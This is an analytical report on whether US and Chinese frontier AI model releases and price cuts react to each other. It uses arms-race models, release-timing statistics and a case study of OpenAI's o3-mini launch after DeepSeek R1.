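# Action–reaction cycles between US and Chinese frontier model releases

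## The labs, their models and how models are priced

Frontier models are AI models whose general capability is at or near the highest available when they are released. A handful of companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. Since early 2025, a strong release in one country has often come within weeks of a strong release in the other, and commentators tend to describe this pattern as a cycle of action and reaction.

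On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better overall in the company's own tests. Five days later Google released three low-cost Gemini models, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80%, three weeks after launching it, a gap that Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) called unusually short. All three leading US labs thus released or repriced models within fourteen days of K3's release. They may have been reacting to it, but these companies release or reprice something in most months, so the timing could also be a coincidence.

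### Who the labs are and what they sell

OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. It sells monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding tool. It also sells developers access to the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back, and charges them by the amount of text. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced lower API prices for its smaller models. It also let subscribers use those models more within the same allowance, and left subscription fees unchanged.

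Anthropic, also in San Francisco, sells its Claude models in the same two ways but focuses more on developers and companies than on the general public. Google, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its AI unit, Google DeepMind, can put Gemini models into search, phones and office software as well as selling access to them. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists both pay-as-you-go use and reserved capacity.

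The Chinese labs are a more mixed group. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer and offers a free chatbot and a cheap API. Moonshot and Zhipu, which is known as Z.ai abroad, rely on subscriptions, API fees and investors' money. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Zhipu's coding subscriptions at $12.60 to $112 a month. Zhipu has been listed on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% as its GLM-5.2 model drew attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A well-received model may add more to such a company's market value than it earns in fees, at least for a while.

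Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger and have other businesses to pay for their AI work. Alibaba makes money from online shopping and cloud computing. It gives away many of its Qwen models and benefits when customers run them on its cloud. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes money mainly from advertising. It also runs the chatbot Doubao and sells access to its models through its own cloud.

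It is unclear how much of the Chinese work pays for itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees were arguing for measures against Chinese models. OpenAI has also run large losses, so losses alone don't separate the two countries. The claim about state money matters more, because that money could let Chinese developers charge low prices without having low costs.

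### Open and closed models

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. US labs mostly keep theirs private and offer what are called closed models, which customers can reach only through the lab's own service or a cloud partner. Chinese labs more often publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a stricter label, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for models that come with their training data and code as well.

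Some US companies have also published model weights. OpenAI published those of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model in December 2026.

Running an open model still takes powerful hardware. The weights of Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so in practice cloud companies and large firms download them, and most other people rent access from those hosts. Once a lab releases the weights, it can't take them back, and its price becomes only one of several for the same model because the hosts set their own.

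A shortage of computing capacity partly explains why a company would give away a model that was expensive to train. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) points out that open weights let other companies run the model for users whom Moonshot can't serve itself. Developers can also set stricter terms for large commercial users. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only that commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. The company changed the licence for K3, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

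### Tokens, API prices and a worked bill

Labs measure text in tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. API prices are in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). Labs usually sell a family of models in several sizes, each with its own price. OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.6, which Willison (2026) quotes, ran from $1 for input and $6 for output on the small version, Luna, to $5 and $30 on the large one, Sol. These price lists are public, and the labs watch them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists Google's prices beside those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

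Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make price lists harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely used model of this type. Customers pay for the intermediate steps as output tokens, so a model with a low price per token can be expensive per task if it writes many of them. K3 launched with its longest reasoning setting as the default, and The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives its cost as about $0.94 per task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol.

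Labs also charge much less for "cached" input, which is text the model has already processed. OpenAI discounts it by 90% and DeepSeek by more than 99%. The discount applies to most of a coding assistant's input, because the assistant sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step.

Suppose such an assistant sends a million input tokens during one job, 900,000 of them cached, and receives 100,000 output tokens. The prices below are those the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other US model did about as well on public tests without costing much more per token.

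| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new input tokens | $0.174 (at $1.74 per million) | $0.075 (at $0.75) |
| 900,000 cached input tokens | $0.013 (at $0.0145) | $0.068 (at $0.075) |
| 100,000 output tokens | $0.348 (at $3.48) | $0.450 (at $4.50) |
| Total | $0.54 | $0.59 |

With caching, DeepSeek is about a tenth cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, DeepSeek costs more, at $2.09 compared with $1.20. If DeepSeek's model needed twice as many output tokens for the same job, its bill with caching would be $0.88. A claim that one lab undercuts another should specify the workload, because relative cost varies by task. On seven sets of test tasks, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

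### How far apart the best models are

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary mostly because people measured different things.

The low figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. He took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

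A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days without either model needing to change. If K3.1 Pro's release is instead dated to 23 October, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's API, the initial lag was 52 days. Raschka also compares open models with closed ones, which works as a comparison of China with the United States only while the best open models are Chinese and no closed Chinese model is better. He could count only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

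The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where a model that is three months behind in general can be much further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart score GLM-5.3 at 160, against 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. A joint US–UK government test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found K3 behind, with an overall score of 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top US models. Shen reported these figures in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in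 cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

CAISI's own estimate, from May 2026, is the high one, at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method comes from school testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 35 models and put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by roughly twelve, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

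DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Labs can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or not, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI is hardly neutral, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

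CAISI's weighting pushes the figure up somewhat. It counted five fields equally, but two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in the DeepSeek evaluation, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both. At the end of the same month Epoch AI, using its own broad index, put the average lag of the best open models since January at four months. The choice of which closed model to treat as equal to an open one can also change the result. In the discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, a reader who dates DeepSeek V4 Pro to 24 April 2026 gets a lag of five months against one group of closed models and eight to nine months against another.

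The eight-month figure is probably the better guide to what DeepSeek's model could do on unfamiliar work in the spring of 2026. On launch day, though, rivals and customers mostly see public scores, on which the Chinese labs look closer. When K3.1 Pro appeared, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on its main index, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

### Releases from o1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

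As far as the record allows, each date below is the day outsiders could first use or download the model. Moonshot released the weights for its last two models 11 and 12 days after launching the paid service. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks. The dates for o1 and Claude Fable 5 are calculated from Raschka's counts.

| Release | Lab | Model | Weights | Source for the date |
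|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1 (preview version) | closed | Raschka |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | open | Lambert |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | open | Lambert (month) |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | closed | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | open | Lambert |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | open | Lambert |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | open | Lambert |
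| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | open | CAISI |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | open | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | closed | Raschka |
| Early July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | closed | Axios |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | open from 27 July | Moonshot AI |
| 21 July 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | closed | Google Cloud |
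| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | closed | Forlini |
| August 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | open | Lambert |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open from 4 November | Willison |

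## What counts as a reaction, and how to tell it from coincidence

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek R1, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after Kimi K3. In each pair, the later release counts as a reaction only if the earlier one helped cause it, and dates alone can't establish that. Scholars of the nuclear arms race spent decades on the same problem. Their simplest model applies easily to AI labs, as do most of the objections to it.

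### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write the causes of war as equations. He published a first version in 1919, but the work found a wide readership only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces what later researchers did with it. Two hostile countries hold amounts of arms x and y, which change over time as follows:

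dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx are the reactions, which make each country add arms faster the more its rival has. The terms −ax and −by slow each country down as its own stock grows, which Richardson attributed to fatigue. The constants g and h, which he called grievances, stand for whatever pushes a country to arm regardless of its rival's arsenal. Britain's official policy before 1914 resembled the term ky, since it aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

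Let x be the number of notable models that US labs release each month and y the number that Chinese labs release, with a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1. If both sides start at one release a month, each side's pace at first rises by 0.5 × 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.5 per unit of time. At 1.5 releases a month the increase has slowed to 0.25, and at 2 it stops. With no reaction (k = l = 0), both sides would have stayed at 1, so in this example half of all releases happen because of the rival. If only the US labs react (l = 0), the Chinese pace stays at 1 and the US pace settles at 1.5, which would be a reaction but not a cycle.

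When the two sides are alike, the pace settles at g/(a − k), so a k of 0.9 would give ten releases a month. Once k reaches a (or, for unequal sides, once kl reaches ab), both paces grow without limit. Labs could be in a cycle and still release models at a steady rate, although people who talk about an arms race usually mean the runaway case.

Two sides that ignore each other, each with an internal drive of 2, also settle at two releases a month. Smith calls this an identification problem because different models predict the same data. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations, but purely internal pressures in each alliance, or a shared response to a third power, could have produced the same curve.

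A change on only one side would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose something at home raises the American drive g from 1 to 2. With reaction, the US pace settles at 3.33 and the Chinese pace rises from 2 to 2.67, even though the Chinese drive h hasn't changed. Without reaction, the Chinese pace stays the same. If g and h rise together, say because a better chip reaches everyone, both sides speed up under either explanation, so an observer can't tell whether they are reacting to each other.

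### The dispute over the nuclear arms race

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, did much to popularize the phrase "action-reaction", which he used in a speech on 18 September 1967. The arms-control scholar Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), quotes his argument that nuclear build-ups on either side, even potential ones, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Part of McNamara's explanation, in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), was that cautious planners must assume the worst plausible case about an opponent's forces and intentions. If both sides do that, each builds against a larger force than the other has, and its build-up gives the other a real reason to worry. McNamara had done this himself in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to buy double the estimated requirement for strategic forces.

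In *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (*Scientific American*, April 1969), George Rathjens, an MIT scholar who had served on defence science panels, warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. He thought neither side could slow down without knowing more about what the other had and wanted.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist, objected in two 1974 *Foreign Policy* articles that the record did not show the spiral. He checked the accuracy of US intelligence forecasts and charted American weapons and spending. He argued that officials had guessed too low as well as too high, and that neither kind of error had to produce bigger budgets. The total number of US strategic weapons had fallen. He also called the action–reaction idea a "portentous tautology". That criticism is partly fair, because if every later step counts as a reaction, no record could contradict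 the theory.

People still disagree about Wohlstetter's data. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends them as neutral evidence. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather was Wohlstetter's main opponent, replies that Wohlstetter chose to count missiles and neglected warheads, which the United States was adding quickly by putting several on each missile. He adds that Washington regularly overestimated Soviet multiple-warhead systems and missile accuracy. Both men may have their numbers right. Whether there was a race depends partly on what is counted. The same is true of AI, where an analyst can count only flagship models, count all models, or include price cuts as well.

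A rival school held that domestic forces mostly drove weapons programmes. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought that the histories of individual weapons made the action–reaction scheme doubtful at best, and saw arms policy as "inner-directed". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) collect further evidence for this view in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They cite Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress that the Soviets built weapons whether the United States was building or cutting its own. In Richardson's terms, Brown was describing a large h and an l near zero. The three also argue that restraint can backfire. One former official told them that McNamara gave Soviet planners a fixed target to build against when he froze the number of US missile silos at 1,000.

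Trachtenberg and his co-authors oppose the claim that American programmes drive arms races, and they rely heavily on interviews with former officials who agree with them. Two older studies they quote deserve more weight. A 1981 Pentagon history found complex mutual influence and rejected all sweeping generalisations, including those about Soviet designs. A 1995 study for the Pentagon concluded that Soviet planners responded to qualitative advances in American technology, but that the number of Soviet weapons resulted from the arms industry's need for steady production. Similarly, a rival might influence what an AI lab's next model does or costs without affecting how many models the lab ships.

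According to Smith, statisticians who fitted Richardson's equations to military data found little evidence of stable reactions. The strongest evidence came from India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but even that relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Smith also warns that the model is loose enough that researchers can keep changing the measure, time lag or period until the result confirms what they already believed.

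### What the equations leave out when the rivals are firms

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but firms do at least consider profit. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Before any disaster, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. A rival's advance lowers both this rate and the amount that the firm's own next step would add to it, so the advance gives the firm no automatic reason to hurry.

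Whether the firms race depends on how heavily they discount the future, how dangerous further progress is and what each expects of the other. Under some conditions, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Richardson's model, by contrast, has a fixed k and normally has at most one resting point. For a real lab, k might even be negative, because a lab that sees a much stronger rival model may drop a product or delay its own launch until it has something better.

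Labs also keep new capabilities private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes running ahead more attractive, because the rival can't respond until later. Secrecy also makes release dates harder to interpret, because a lab that hears rumours of a rival's model can respond before that model is public. A lab that responds by starting a new training run, meanwhile, may have nothing to release for months.

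If a third lab joins the worked example and every lab reacts to each of the other two with strength 0.5, any pair on its own would settle at two releases a month. The three together never settle, because the two reactions cancel the fatigue term and each lab's pace keeps growing by 1 per unit of time. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. In practice labs would run short of chips and staff, but the basic equations don't include resource limits. They also treat each country as a single actor, so they can't separate a reaction to a foreign lab from a reaction to a domestic one.

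Theories about a single firm offer an explanation similar to domestic drives. *Real Option AI* (2025) derives release timing from a lab's concern for its reputation and its choice between cheap, reversible updates and costly changes of direction. It predicts long quiet spells, sudden jumps and frequent small patches, without including a rival among its basic elements. These predictions still need testing, but the theory shows that a burst of releases needn't have a foreign trigger.

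### Defining a reaction

A reaction is an action that would have come later, cost users more or not happened at all without the rival's action. Identifying one means comparing what a lab did with what it would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe directly. Reactions also vary in size. If K3 made Anthropic launch a finished model two days early, that was a reaction, though a trivial one. A launch two months early would matter much more, because the lab would have had to give up work it had meant to finish.

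Two labs that follow separate plans will sometimes release models in the same week by chance. A common cause is harder to rule out than coincidence because it produces a real pattern. New chips can reach several labs in the same quarter, a published technique can give them all the same idea, and a conference or holiday can give them the same deadline.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a cluster of releases around the Lunar New Year in early 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5. It attributes the cluster to implicit coordination, because people in China spend a lot of time online during the holiday and every lab expects the others to launch then. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The paper also lists three American models that "followed in quick succession". One of them, GPT-5.3-Codex,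 came out on 5 February, eleven days before Qwen 3.5, which shows how easily a release that was only close in time can be mistaken for one that came after.

Even a well-documented cluster of releases around a holiday wouldn't show whether the labs were reacting to each other. A lab might choose the holiday because users have free time, which it would do even without rivals. But if it brings its launch forward because it expects rivals to take the attention, it is reacting to them, even though it may release first. Such pre-emption meets the definition of a reaction, although most observers look for a release that comes after a rival's.

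A lab may copy a rival's technique and put it into a model that it would have released on the same day anyway. Only the copying is then a reaction, which is one reason to test dates, prices and techniques separately. Developers may also hurry without reacting to any particular rival. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied models that developers had adapted from open models and posted on the sharing site Hugging Face. Models tended to win less recognition if they took longer to appear or appeared among many competitors. This gives such developers a reason to hurry whether their competitors are in China or the US.

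### Why closeness in time proves little

If US releases fall at random, independently of Chinese releases, at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of at least one in a given 14-day period is 1 − e^(−14λ). At two releases a month, the expected number in 14 days is 0.93 and the chance of at least one is 61%. At four a month, the chance is 85%.

The actual pace in 2026 was in this range. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least ten notable models from February through July. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* names Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI dates the Pro version of GPT-5.4 to 5 March, and TensorFeed, an anonymous news aggregator, dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, and *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) dates Claude Sonnet 5 to 30 June. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The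 list probably misses some smaller models, and adding any would raise the chance of a coincidence.

Two studies with other purposes offer a check on how often models are released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models in their analyses fix their methods in advance, then run them on the next model released. From a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026, they would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model in the study's set, with a median of 10.3 days. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies share prices around AI releases, using a stricter list of 29 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Its data on AI use run from January 2024 to April 2026.

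| Basis of the count | Releases | Expected in 14 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading US labs, February to July 2026 | at least 10 in 181 days | 0.77 | 54% |
| The same labs, 1 June to 15 July 2026 | at least 3 in 45 days | 0.93 | 61% |
| Preregistration study, August 2025 to May 2026 | one per 14.5 days | 0.97 | 62% |
| Stock-return study, to April 2026 | 29 in about 28 months | 0.48 | 38% |

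The second row stops on the day before K3's release so that no reaction to K3 can inflate the baseline. If the first row stops there too, its figure falls to 49%. By most of these counts, a Chinese lab that picked a launch date at random would have at least an even chance of seeing a notable US release within two weeks. The stricter list gives a lower figure, and an observer who counts only flagships should use something like it.

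The 61% figure assumes that releases come at random times. Two releases a month spaced exactly 15 days apart would raise it to 93%, and two that always came on the same day would lower it to 37%. The waiting times in the preregistration study suggest that random timing is a fair approximation. Their mean was 14.5 days, which under random timing would give a median of 10.1 days, and the observed median was 10.3. The longest gap fell during the winter break of December 2025 and January 2026, so holidays do have some effect on timing.

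Coincidence is even harder to rule out in months with many releases. Google alone made three Gemini 4 models generally available between 10 and 18 November 2026, all within 14 days of Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

It helps to count the American releases before a Chinese launch as well as those after it. Two American models came out in the week before DeepSeek V4 Pro's release on 24 April 2026. They were a test version of xAI's Grok 4.3, which Epoch AI dates to 17 April, and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Had DeepSeek launched ten days earlier, both would have looked like responses. If Chinese launches trigger American ones, US releases should be more common after them than before, although US labs releasing early to pre-empt a Chinese launch would reduce the difference.

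The weeks after K3 are harder to dismiss as coincidence, because all three leading US labs released or repriced something within 14 days. If each lab independently does so about once a month, the chance of all three doing so in a given fortnight is 5%. If each does so twice a month, the chance is 22%. But people noticed K3 partly because so much happened after it. Over ten Chinese launches, the 5% chance becomes a 41% chance that at least one is followed by such a fortnight. The 14-day window may also have been chosen to fit the events, since OpenAI's price cut came on the fourteenth day.

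### Evidence that can do better

The best evidence of whether a launch was a reaction is the schedule the lab had set before its rival acted. For o3-mini, this is the launch date OpenAI had in mind on 19 January 2025, the day before R1 appeared. A launch well ahead of a firm plan is strong evidence of a reaction, especially if nothing else changed in between. A launch on the planned day is evidence against a reaction, but weaker than it might seem, because software projects often run late and the rival's release may be why this one was on time.

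Internal documents, such as emails and board papers, come next. They can show both the old plan and why it changed, but they seldom become public except through leaks and lawsuits. They can also mislead, because an employee who already wanted an earlier launch has an incentive to cite a frightening competitor.

Public statements are weaker evidence unless they go against the speaker's interest. An American company that wants power plants or lighter regulation gains from telling officials that China leaves it no choice. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former technology official in the Obama administration, said the race was more deeply built into Chinese policy, while in the United States it served more as an after-the-fact rationalisation. Edelman was talking about governments, but labs have similar temptations. An executive who admits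 that a rival's model forced a price cut, or that the company shortened its testing, is more believable because the admission is damaging.

Changes aimed at the product under threat can also reveal a reaction. If a cheap Chinese coding model appears and a US lab cuts the price of only its competing model, a general fall in costs is a less likely explanation. A comparison group makes this evidence more rigorous. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) takes four US policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024 and counts how often developers copied public software projects each week. It separates language-model projects from others, so that something affecting all software in a given week isn't mistaken for an effect of the policy. The same design could compare US products that face a close Chinese substitute with products that don't. It would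 still have to account for American competitors, which threaten the same products.

Statistical tests on release dates come last because they can show only an average tendency, not whether a particular release was a reaction. The simplest test keeps the Chinese dates fixed and counts how many have a US release in the following 14 days. A computer then shuffles the US dates thousands of times and repeats the count. If the real count is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled counts, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling only within each quarter would remove much of the effect of holidays and chip deliveries.

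Nobody appears to have published such a test for US and Chinese models. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) comes closest, applying a Granger test to shares of AI research papers. The test checks whether one series' past improves predictions of another beyond what that other series' own past provides. The US share of publications helped to predict China's later share (p = 0.017), while the evidence for the opposite direction was weaker (p = 0.061). The study tested twelve such relationships among China, the United States, the European Union and India, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance 46% of the time. Publication shares are also poorly suited to a Granger test because one region's gain is automatically a loss for the rest. According to the study, a Granger test doesn't establish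 causation.

A proper test of release dates would have few cases. If ten Chinese releases each had a 61% chance of being followed by a US release within 14 days, nine or more would be followed by one about 5% of the time by luck alone. At four US releases a month, all ten would be followed by one 19% of the time, so even a perfect record would not rule out coincidence. A three-day window lowers the 61% chance to 18%, but it would include reactions only from labs that already had a finished model waiting.

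## Whether rival models bring release dates forward

OpenAI announced a rough date for o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so outsiders can compare the actual launch date with that plan. No US lab had published such a plan before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, so the evidence for that month has to come from when the labs built and tested the models they released afterwards.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek in January 2025

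On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller, cheaper o3-mini. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, Quartz reported. Outside researchers had until 10 January to apply to test the models for safety, according to All Things How. On 17 January Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and was starting the release process. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, when is ChatGPT o3-mini coming out?* (2025) quotes his timetable as "~a couple of weeks".

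DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. On maths and science tests it was about level with o1, then OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could use it free in DeepSeek's chatbot. Altman said on 23 January that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini, and on 26 January that subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, would get 100 o3-mini queries a day.

Investors took longer to respond. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) dates the main price movements to 24–27 January, after early usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% on the 27th. That night Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and "pull up some releases" (full text in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, 2025). OpenAI released o3-mini on Friday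 31 January.

### How many days OpenAI could have gained

WIRED reported that OpenAI had brought the launch of o3-mini forward because of R1 and that staff had worked overtime. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeated the claim about the date, but the number of days can't be calculated without the original date. OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*. Other reporters mostly agreed with OpenAI. Warren wrote in *OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version* that the model was arriving on time, exactly two weeks after Altman's post. The Bloomberg report in Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek* called the timing expected.

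Both accounts could be true, because Altman had never named a day. Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* quotes the December estimate as "around the end of January", and the estimate on the 17th was "a couple of weeks". Either could include the first week of February. The day before the launch, BGR expected o3-mini that Thursday or Friday, or the following week at the latest, and thought even the later date would fit OpenAI's plan.

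If OpenAI had been aiming for 31 January all along, the release came no earlier than planned. If it had been aiming for Monday 3 February, the release came three days early, including a weekend. If the target was Friday 7 February, it came a week early. If the target was much later than that, then on 17 January, when the model was finished and OpenAI had no R1 to worry about, Altman promised a date his company didn't expect to meet.

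Overtime alone probably couldn't have saved more than a week either. If staff had done 50% more work each day from the day R1 appeared, they would have done 16.5 days' work in the eleven days before the launch, saving 5.5 days. If the extra effort began only after Altman's post, three days before the launch, they would have saved only 1.5 days. OpenAI could have gained more time by skipping some of the remaining work, such as part of the testing.

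These figures measure the launch against OpenAI's plan, but without R1 and the overtime, o3-mini might have been a week or two late. If so, OpenAI reacted to R1 while still keeping to its original schedule.

Altman's promise to speed up releases is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had reason to reassure investors. A Chinese competitor had just frightened them, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion. OpenAI also had an interest in its later claim that o3-mini was on schedule, since this made the company look unhurried. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, similarly told reporters that DeepSeek was level with where OpenAI had been some months earlier, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal*. The internal schedule isn't available, but R1 most likely moved o3-mini's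 release by a few days, if at all.

Altman had spoken of "some releases", in the plural. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February. OpenAI had never publicly announced a date for it, so outsiders can't tell whether it came early.

OpenAI did not bring forward the release of the full o3. It had promised in January to speed up, and had described o3 as coming "shortly after" o3-mini, but on 12 February Altman announced that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision on 4 April, and o3 came out on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. He gave several reasons for the reversal, none of which concerned DeepSeek: combining the models had proved harder than expected, OpenAI wanted enough computing capacity for the demand it foresaw, and it now thought it could make GPT-5 much better than first planned.

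### Free access and visible reasoning

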